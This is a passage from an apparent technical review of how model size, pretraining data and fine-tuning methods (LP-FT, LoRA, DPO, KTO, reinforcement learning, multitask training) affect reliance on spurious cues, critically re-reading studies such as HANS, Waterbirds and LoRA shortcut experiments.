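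Afterwards the models answered questions about 5,000 people who appeared in pretraining but not in the fine-tuning questions, and about 5,000 who appeared in neither. The stronger the link between surnames and facts, the fewer facts the models recalled and the less often they abstained on questions about unfamiliar people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones on either measure.

Limited capacity probably didn't hold the small models back, since 10,000 people with six facts each make only 60,000 facts. In this task, the model is meant to memorize each person's record, and the surname is the shortcut that generalizes. On Waterbirds, by contrast, memorizing exceptions is the failure, because it doesn't help the model classify new birds. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified type of model, any version that generalizes well must learn correlations like the one with surname,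 while a version that only memorizes can avoid them but hardly generalizes. If this result carries over to language models, making the model larger would not remove the problem, because the ability to generalize that makes a larger model useful would also make it guess from the surname.

The surname link was present in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The experiment therefore resembles the cases where pretraining supplies the spurious cue, and it doesn't show how model size affects reliance on the heuristic when pretraining contains evidence against it.

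### Separating size from pretraining data

Developers usually train their larger models on more data, so comparisons between public models mix the effects of model size and training data. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, separated the two effects using 194 public CLIP-type image-text models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA hair color and UrbanCars. UrbanCars images show city or country cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow, so the background and the object are both spurious features.

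The first two number columns give rank correlations over all 194 models. For the last column, Sarridis and colleagues found 26 pairs of models with the same family, pretraining data and image settings. Within each pair, only the size of the image network differed.

| Test | Correlation with parameters | Correlation with amount of pretraining data | Average effect of size in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
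| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points |

Larger models tended to do better on CelebA's worst group, but not in the matched pairs, where the larger model did worse in 16 of 26. Most of the correlation presumably comes from things that accompany size, such as more pretraining data. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, so the average isn't good evidence that size does harm.

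Pretraining data also mattered a great deal. Models trained on a filtered set of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two averages cover different models, so some of it may come from differences in model design.

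None of these models was fine-tuned, so they had no counterexamples to learn from. If the main benefit of size is that larger models learn more from a few counterexamples, this test can't detect it.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found that, among newer image-text models that answer questions about pictures, larger versions outperformed smaller ones in 74.8% of comparisons. The exceptions were mostly questions about visual perception, spatial relations across several images, and certain science subjects. The paper suggests several reasons for these exceptions, including that larger models may be more likely to choose plausible wrong options. The larger models were also typically trained on more data, possibly including some of the test questions, and the study can't rule out that this affected the comparisons.

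The next table lists what each study kept constant as models grew.

| Study | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Effect of size on rare groups or on learned cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues | One fixed network (Waterbirds) | Same, rare groups upweighted | Worse |
| Pham and colleagues | Same | Same | Better or unchanged |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Same | Same | Better with suitable class balance |
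| Murray and colleagues | Same model family | Same in the first stage | Little change |
| Wang and colleagues | Same | Same | Little change |
| Sarridis and colleagues, matched pairs | Same | None | Mixed |

Extra pretraining data alone can't explain the benefit of size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, because Pham and colleagues and LaBonte and colleagues found that benefit with the data held fixed. A larger network can learn more from the same images or text. The fall in intrinsic dimension as models grow is consistent with this.

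No study in the table corrects for ordinary accuracy, as effective robustness does, so some of the gains may come from larger models being better at the task. Counterexamples account for a large part of the errors that remain once a model handles the easy cases, so a small gain in average accuracy can accompany a large gain on counterexamples at any model size. BERT large's lead over BERT base was much wider on HANS than on MNLI, but for this reason the difference is not clear evidence of a specific resistance to the overlap heuristic. To settle the question, researchers would need to pretrain models of several sizes on the same data and compare the larger models' gain on counterexamples with the gain that smaller models show when their ordinary accuracy rises by the same amount.

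## How the method of fine-tuning changes the outcome

The method of fine-tuning affects how much of its pretrained knowledge a model keeps, but no method reliably prevents a model from adopting a heuristic that its training data never contradict. Most experiments so far have added a new output layer with random weights and then updated every weight at once. Starting from a random output layer can itself damage the pretrained knowledge.

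### A random output layer can distort good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared training the whole network with training only the output layer on frozen features. They adapted pretrained networks to six image datasets and tested them on ten others with the same classes but different kinds of image. For example, they trained one network to classify sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. They also tried the two methods in sequence, training the output layer first and then the whole network.

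| Method | Familiar images, average | Unfamiliar images, average | Sketches to other pictures | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers at once | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Training all layers at once beat training only the output layer on just two of the ten unfamiliar test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, both designed to closely resemble the training images.

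A network with three weights shows how the damage happens. It computes

$$\hat y = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2).$$

Suppose the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$, pretraining has left $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and $x_2$ is zero in every fine-tuning example. The gradient for each $b_i$ is proportional to $v\,x_i$ times the error, so $b_2$ never changes. With small steps, $v$ and $b_1$ change while $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant, until $v\,b_1 = 1$ and the network fits every example. The table shows where training ends for three starting values of $v$.

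| $v$ at the start | $v$ at the end | $b_1$ at the end | Response to $x_1$ | Response to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1 (output layer trained first) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct response to each input is 1. The training loss is zero in every row, so you can't tell from the fine-tuning data that the response to $x_2$ has become wrong.

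Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for two-layer linear networks. Even with perfect pretrained features, full fine-tuning from a random output layer leaves some error on unfamiliar inputs throughout training, while training the output layer first leaves none. Stopping early therefore shouldn't help much. When they used the unfamiliar images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for training the output layer alone.

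On one dataset of animals, fine-tuning moved a network's features by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, a small difference in the predicted direction. Training the output layer first cut both distances to about 0.001. The advantage depends on good pretrained features, though. With features from an older pretraining method, full fine-tuning could do better on unfamiliar images than training the output layer alone.

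None of the ten tests targets a known spurious feature. The two-step method protects knowledge about inputs missing from the fine-tuning data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining also helps most on such inputs. A spurious feature is present in the fine-tuning data, so the output layer learns to use it even when all the layers below are frozen, unless its training examples are balanced, as in last-layer retraining.

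### What RoBERTa loses on HANS

A language model can do a task without a new output layer by using the one it already has for predicting words. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) turned each inference pair into a sentence with a blank between premise and hypothesis. RoBERTa-large filled the blank, and they read "yes" as entailment, "maybe" as neutral and "no" as contradiction. They tested the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tuned it on up to 512 examples per label. They did the same for the Quora pairs and SNLI, whose challenge set, the Scramble Test, also targets word overlap. The table gives medians over five samples of training data, as accuracy for inference and F-scores for paraphrase.

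| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| 512 examples per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the pretrained weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| The same, with a new output layer and no penalty | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

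Fine-tuning raised scores on every ordinary test set but lowered them on every challenge set. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, accuracy fell below 10% on the non-entailment pairs and reached 100% on the entailment pairs, so the model had switched almost completely to the overlap heuristic. A randomly initialized output layer can't be the cause of this switch, since the prompted model has none, although adding one lowered the HANS score by another two points.

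A lack of counterexamples is the more likely cause. They are so rare in MNLI that a random sample of 1,536 pairs should contain only one to three. Tu and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of MNLI, scored 77.1% on HANS. Together, the two studies suggest that accuracy on HANS first falls and then rises as the fine-tuning set grows. The comparison is rough because the studies used different code and output layers, but the free-energy account predicts this pattern when the share of counterexamples stays fixed.

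Utama and colleagues treated the loss as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Their remedy adds a penalty to the ordinary loss $L_{\text{FT}}$:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{FT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ are the pretrained weights, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ grows during training so that the task counts for more towards the end. This is the same squared distance that a Gaussian prior centered on the pretrained weights adds to the free energy. It recovered about 70% of the loss on HANS and about a third of the losses on PAWS and Scramble, and cost between 0.5 and 1.6 points on the ordinary tests. Freezing the lowest 18 layers protected HANS slightly better (61.6%), but MNLI accuracy fell to 76.5% and Scramble accuracy to 45.3%.

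The penalty's benefit stopped growing at around 32 examples per label. The number of epochs made little difference to how strongly the model adopted the heuristic. This is consistent with the benefit of longer fine-tuning on all of MNLI, because extra epochs can only help if there are counterexamples left to learn from. The penalty can at best preserve the pretrained model's behavior, which scores 62.6% on HANS, well below what the model reached with the full set of counterexamples.

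### LoRA and accidental cues

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where $r$ is the rank. For a $768 \times 768$ matrix, a size found in BERT base, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers, while LoRA adjusts 98,304 at rank 64 and 1,536 at rank 1. Such a small correction might leave pretrained knowledge intact, but it may also be enough for the model to learn a spurious heuristic.

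Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, tested this with stray text of the kind found in real datasets, such as dates, country names and leftover HTML tags. In one experiment they added one date at a random place in every training review of one class (positive or negative) and fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 64. They then added a date to each of the 25,000 test reviews. The model assigned 98.7% of them to class 0 if the training dates had been added to class 0 reviews, and 98.0% to class 1 if they had been added to class 1 reviews. A model fine-tuned without added dates split the reviews 56% to 44% between the classes.

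That result comes from data with no counterexamples, since no review of the other class had an added date. Even when the researchers added the cue to only half of a class, it still predicted the class correctly whenever it appeared. The experiments therefore resemble the MSGS tasks with no counterexamples more than they resemble MNLI. They show what happens when an artefact goes unnoticed in one part of a dataset, but not how many counterexamples a LoRA model would need to stop relying on it.

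#### Rank

Mateos Salles and colleagues measure how much a model gains from the cue by subtracting its accuracy on clean test reviews from its accuracy on reviews with the cue in its usual class. When they added one token to half of the reviews in that class, this accuracy gap grew with rank for their smallest model, which has 22 million parameters. When they added tokens equal to 10% of each review's length, the gap shrank with rank, from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64.

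*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a thesis on the same experiments, proposes that using a cue takes only one direction in the space of weight changes, while judging a review takes several. On this account, a faint cue explains enough of the data that extra rank goes into using it better. When the cue is strong, the data it leaves unexplained force the model to learn the task, and extra rank makes room for that. But the cue appeared in half of the class in both settings, so it left the same reviews unexplained. A simpler possibility is that a rank-1 correction has trouble detecting one token in a long review but can easily detect dozens.

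The effect of rank with a single token is also inconsistent. In a 335-million-parameter model, raising the rank from 1 to 64 increased the gap from 0.7 to 3.0 points for country names but reduced it from 4.2 to 3.6 for dates.

#### Larger models and longer training

The paper and the thesis conclude that neither larger models nor longer fine-tuning solves the problem, but their figures support a weaker claim. The table gives the gap for the smallest model with the heavier injection.

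| Training steps | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 30,000 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Longer training reduced the gap by three quarters at rank 1 and by more than a third at rank 64, but never closed it. Longer training also nearly eliminated the effect of rank, so much of the apparent fragility of rank 1 may come from stopping after 500 steps.

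Model size had a similar effect for film reviews. At rank 1, the gap fell from 20.1 points for the smallest model to 0.95 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. But larger models did not always have smaller gaps: Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a gap of 12.3 points after 7,500 steps. The measure also favors accurate models, because a model that gets 97% of clean reviews right can gain at most three points from any cue.

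The weakness also appears under full fine-tuning, so LoRA isn't its source. Mateos Salles fine-tuned five models in full on the film reviews, and their gaps ranged from 1.5 to 14.8 points. The model with the largest gap has 3 billion parameters, and its gap was 1.2 points under LoRA at rank 64 with the heavier injection. This comparison is approximate because Mateos Salles doesn't specify in the thesis how much text the full fine-tuning runs contained.

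With images, freezing the features greatly reduced reliance on a spurious cue in one extreme case. Mateos Salles gave each class in CIFAR-10 its own patch and trained CLIP's image network to predict the class. When every training image had its patch, the gap was 77 to 89 points under LoRA and 17 when only the output layer was trained. When 75% of the images had one, the gap was about 3 to 4 points for both methods, because the network still had to use the objects themselves to classify the images without a patch.

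Fine-tuning all of CLIP, including its text network, with captions such as "An image of a dog" produced gaps below 0.1 points. The thesis attributes this to the captions, which never mention the patch and so anchor the image representations. That may be right, but a caption naming the class contains the same information as a label. CLIP also recognizes CIFAR-10 objects well without any fine-tuning, which leaves little error for a patch to reduce.

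### Learning from preferences

Developers of chat models usually use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to reproduce good answers, then train it on judgments of which answers are better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single answers marked as good or bad.

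Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test questions, averaged over the three models, first at 10% and then at 90%.

| Pattern in the preferred answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
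|---|---|---|---|
| Math: contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1% to 56.7% | 77.5% to 78.1% | 80.2% to 80.7% |
| Math: final answer between 1 and 5 | 53.8% to 64.3% | 78.7% to 77.9% | 80.0% to 75.1% |
| Documents: contain a date | 39.9% to 42.3% | 31.1% to 30.2% | 30.4% to 31.7% |
| Documents: come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9% to 32.0% | 30.5% to 30.1% | 30.2% to 29.0% |
| Documents: are always "no answer" | 46.5% to 10.8% | 30.9% to 28.4% | 30.7% to 20.0% |

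Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in math and that supervised fine-tuning is more robust in questions about documents. That conclusion describes the levels of the scores, but most of the large losses from 10% to 90% were in supervised fine-tuning, and DPO never lost more than 2.5 points on these five tasks.

The training settings could explain both results. Supervised fine-tuning ran for three epochs, compared with one each for DPO and KTO, and used a learning rate nearly seven times DPO's and four times KTO's. The preference-trained models may have stayed closer to the Llama models they started from, which were already good at school math. If so, DPO resisted the patterns for the same reason that penalizing distance from the starting model helps on HANS, and staying close would also explain why it learned less from the documents.

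Many of the patterns are also harmless to accuracy. An answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct, so a model could fully adopt the habit without becoming less accurate. Larger models were not consistently less affected. After supervised fine-tuning on data with 90% "no answer", the 70-billion-parameter model scored 7.0%, lower than the two smaller models.

### Learning from rewards

Lovering and colleagues found, using labeled examples, that a model needs more counterexamples when the intended feature is harder to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes text and receives a score for it. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews, positively if the prompt contained the intended feature and negatively if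 it didn't. A separate model scored the sentiment. The table lists the share of counterexamples GPT-2 needed before it earned a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature.

| Intended feature of the prompt | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Starts with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
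| "Film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign (two versions) | Number sign | 1.33 and 1.58 | None |
| Starts with a dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

Lovering and colleagues' account predicts this order, and the last row reverses the features of the first. But the 50% figure overstates what the model learned. At that rate, three quarters of the training prompts call for negative text. GPT-2's reward collapsed on prompts with both features, which suggests it had settled on writing negative text every time. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature.

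Reinforcement learning may need more counterexamples than supervised training. Lovering and colleagues' task is to spot a 1, and its intended and spurious features are about equally extractable. A small transformer trained on this task with rewards earned more than 90% of the maximum reward with 10% counterexamples, while the recurrent network that Lovering and colleagues trained on labels made no errors with 0.1%. The networks and datasets differ, so this hundredfold difference is only weak evidence. One plausible reason for it is that a model trained with rewards learns how good its answer was but not what a better one would have been.

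In most of the tasks, GPT-2 also failed on prompts that had the intended feature without the cue, a combination that never occurred in training. Counterexamples taught it that the cue was not sufficient, but it often still behaved as if the cue were necessary.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Instruction data often come from templates, so questions of the same kind tend to share a sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to rely on this link. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models already pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, on 21,606 facts about people, places, organizations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for example, used sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They then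 asked for the same facts using another type's sentence pattern.

| Model size | Usual pattern | Another type's pattern | Usual pattern with antonyms | Reworded in a new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 84% |

Larger models were more robust to rewording, but not to a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. Replacing words with their opposites had little effect as long as the pattern stayed the same.

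The models' behavior may be more reasonable than these results suggest. The sentences state only that two things are associated, and a person is associated with a birthplace, an occupation and an employer. The pattern may be the only clue to which of these the question is about, and no fact in the training data appeared in the wrong pattern. In that case, a model that follows the pattern is using the best evidence available.

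Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models trained on real instruction data. When they swapped synonyms into the prompts, OLMo-2-7B judged the sentiment of tweets with 85% accuracy on "in-domain" prompts and 48% on "cross-domain" prompts. But they counted a prompt as in-domain if the model had answered its original wording correctly, and as cross-domain if it hadn't. A model that fails on one wording will usually fail on a near-copy, so some drop would appear even if the model had learned no link between syntax and subject. GPT-4o showed a similar drop, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its training included this dataset. The controlled experiment is stronger evidence, and both it and the Tülu 3 results indicate that size does little to stop a model from learning correlations in its instruction data.

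### Keeping the pretraining task during fine-tuning

Another way to preserve pretrained knowledge is to continue pretraining alongside the new task. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) kept training BERT to predict hidden words, and an image transformer to fill in hidden parts of pictures, using only the fine-tuning data. They also penalized large activations in the last layer the two tasks share. Unlike Tu and colleagues' multi-task training, this method needs no extra labeled data.

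The reasoning starts from a simplified case in which the intended feature varies more than the spurious one. To restore an input after adding noise, the best weight on feature $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the feature's variance within a class and $\mu_i$ is its average, which is 1 or −1 depending on the class. With a variance of 0.6 for the intended feature, 0.1 for the spurious one and 1 for the noise, the weights are 0.62 and 0.52. Filling in inputs therefore favors the intended feature, and a limit on the shared layer forces the features to compete. In a simulation with that limit, the second task raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 94%. Without the limit, accuracy fell from 48% to zero. Nothing guarantees that the intended feature varies more in real data.

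The table shows worst-group accuracy on real data, with and without pretraining. The last column shows results for a common remedy, which is to train a model and then train a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues chose the best version of each model using a validation set with group labels.

| Data | Pretrained | Ordinary training | With the pretraining task and the penalty | More weight on mistakes |
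|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | No | 10.1% | 12.0% | 49.9% |
| Waterbirds | Yes | 85.4% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| CivilComments (5% sample) | No | 54.0% | 56.2% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments (5% sample) | Yes | 67.4% | 69.4% | 68.0% |

The paper concludes that the method needs pretraining, since a network can't learn to fill in images from a few thousand examples. But the gain in this table is about two points in every row, similar in size to the spread between runs. When models were chosen by average accuracy, the method gained 3.2 points on Waterbirds with pretraining and lost 2.9 without it. The clearer result is that no remedy added much once the network was pretrained. Upweighting mistakes gained 40 points on Waterbirds when training started from random weights, and half a point when it started from pretrained ones.

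### Choosing the data before the method

A useful first step in fine-tuning a model is to estimate how many counterexamples the training set contains. Their number matters more than their share of the data, so models fine-tuned on small training sets are the most likely to rely on heuristics, even when the set is a random sample of a good large one. The 405 pairs that Min and colleagues added improved BERT on subject-object swaps far more than any of the methods above improved RoBERTa on HANS. If collecting counterexamples is impractical, a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights is worth trying. Training the output layer first takes little extra effort and may help on unfamiliar inputs.

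LoRA's rank isn't a useful setting for controlling reliance on cues, because its effect changes direction with the amount of injected text and nearly disappears with longer training. Cleaning the data is more promising. Mateos Salles and colleagues point out that few single words predict the label well in ordinary datasets, so counting how often each word occurs with each label will expose many artefacts. Having a language model paraphrase the training texts removed stray markup and exclamation marks, but it usually kept dates and country names, treating them as content. Word counts also can't find cues like sentence structure or word overlap, so someone has to think of those cues and write test examples in which they point to the wrong answer.

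Such a test set also helps in choosing between versions of a model. Choosing the version with the best worst-group accuracy instead of the best average accuracy raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning from 51.6% to 67.4% on the CivilComments sample and from 80.1% to 85.4% on Waterbirds. Both gains are larger than those from changing the training method on the same pretrained models, and they required group labels only for the validation examples.
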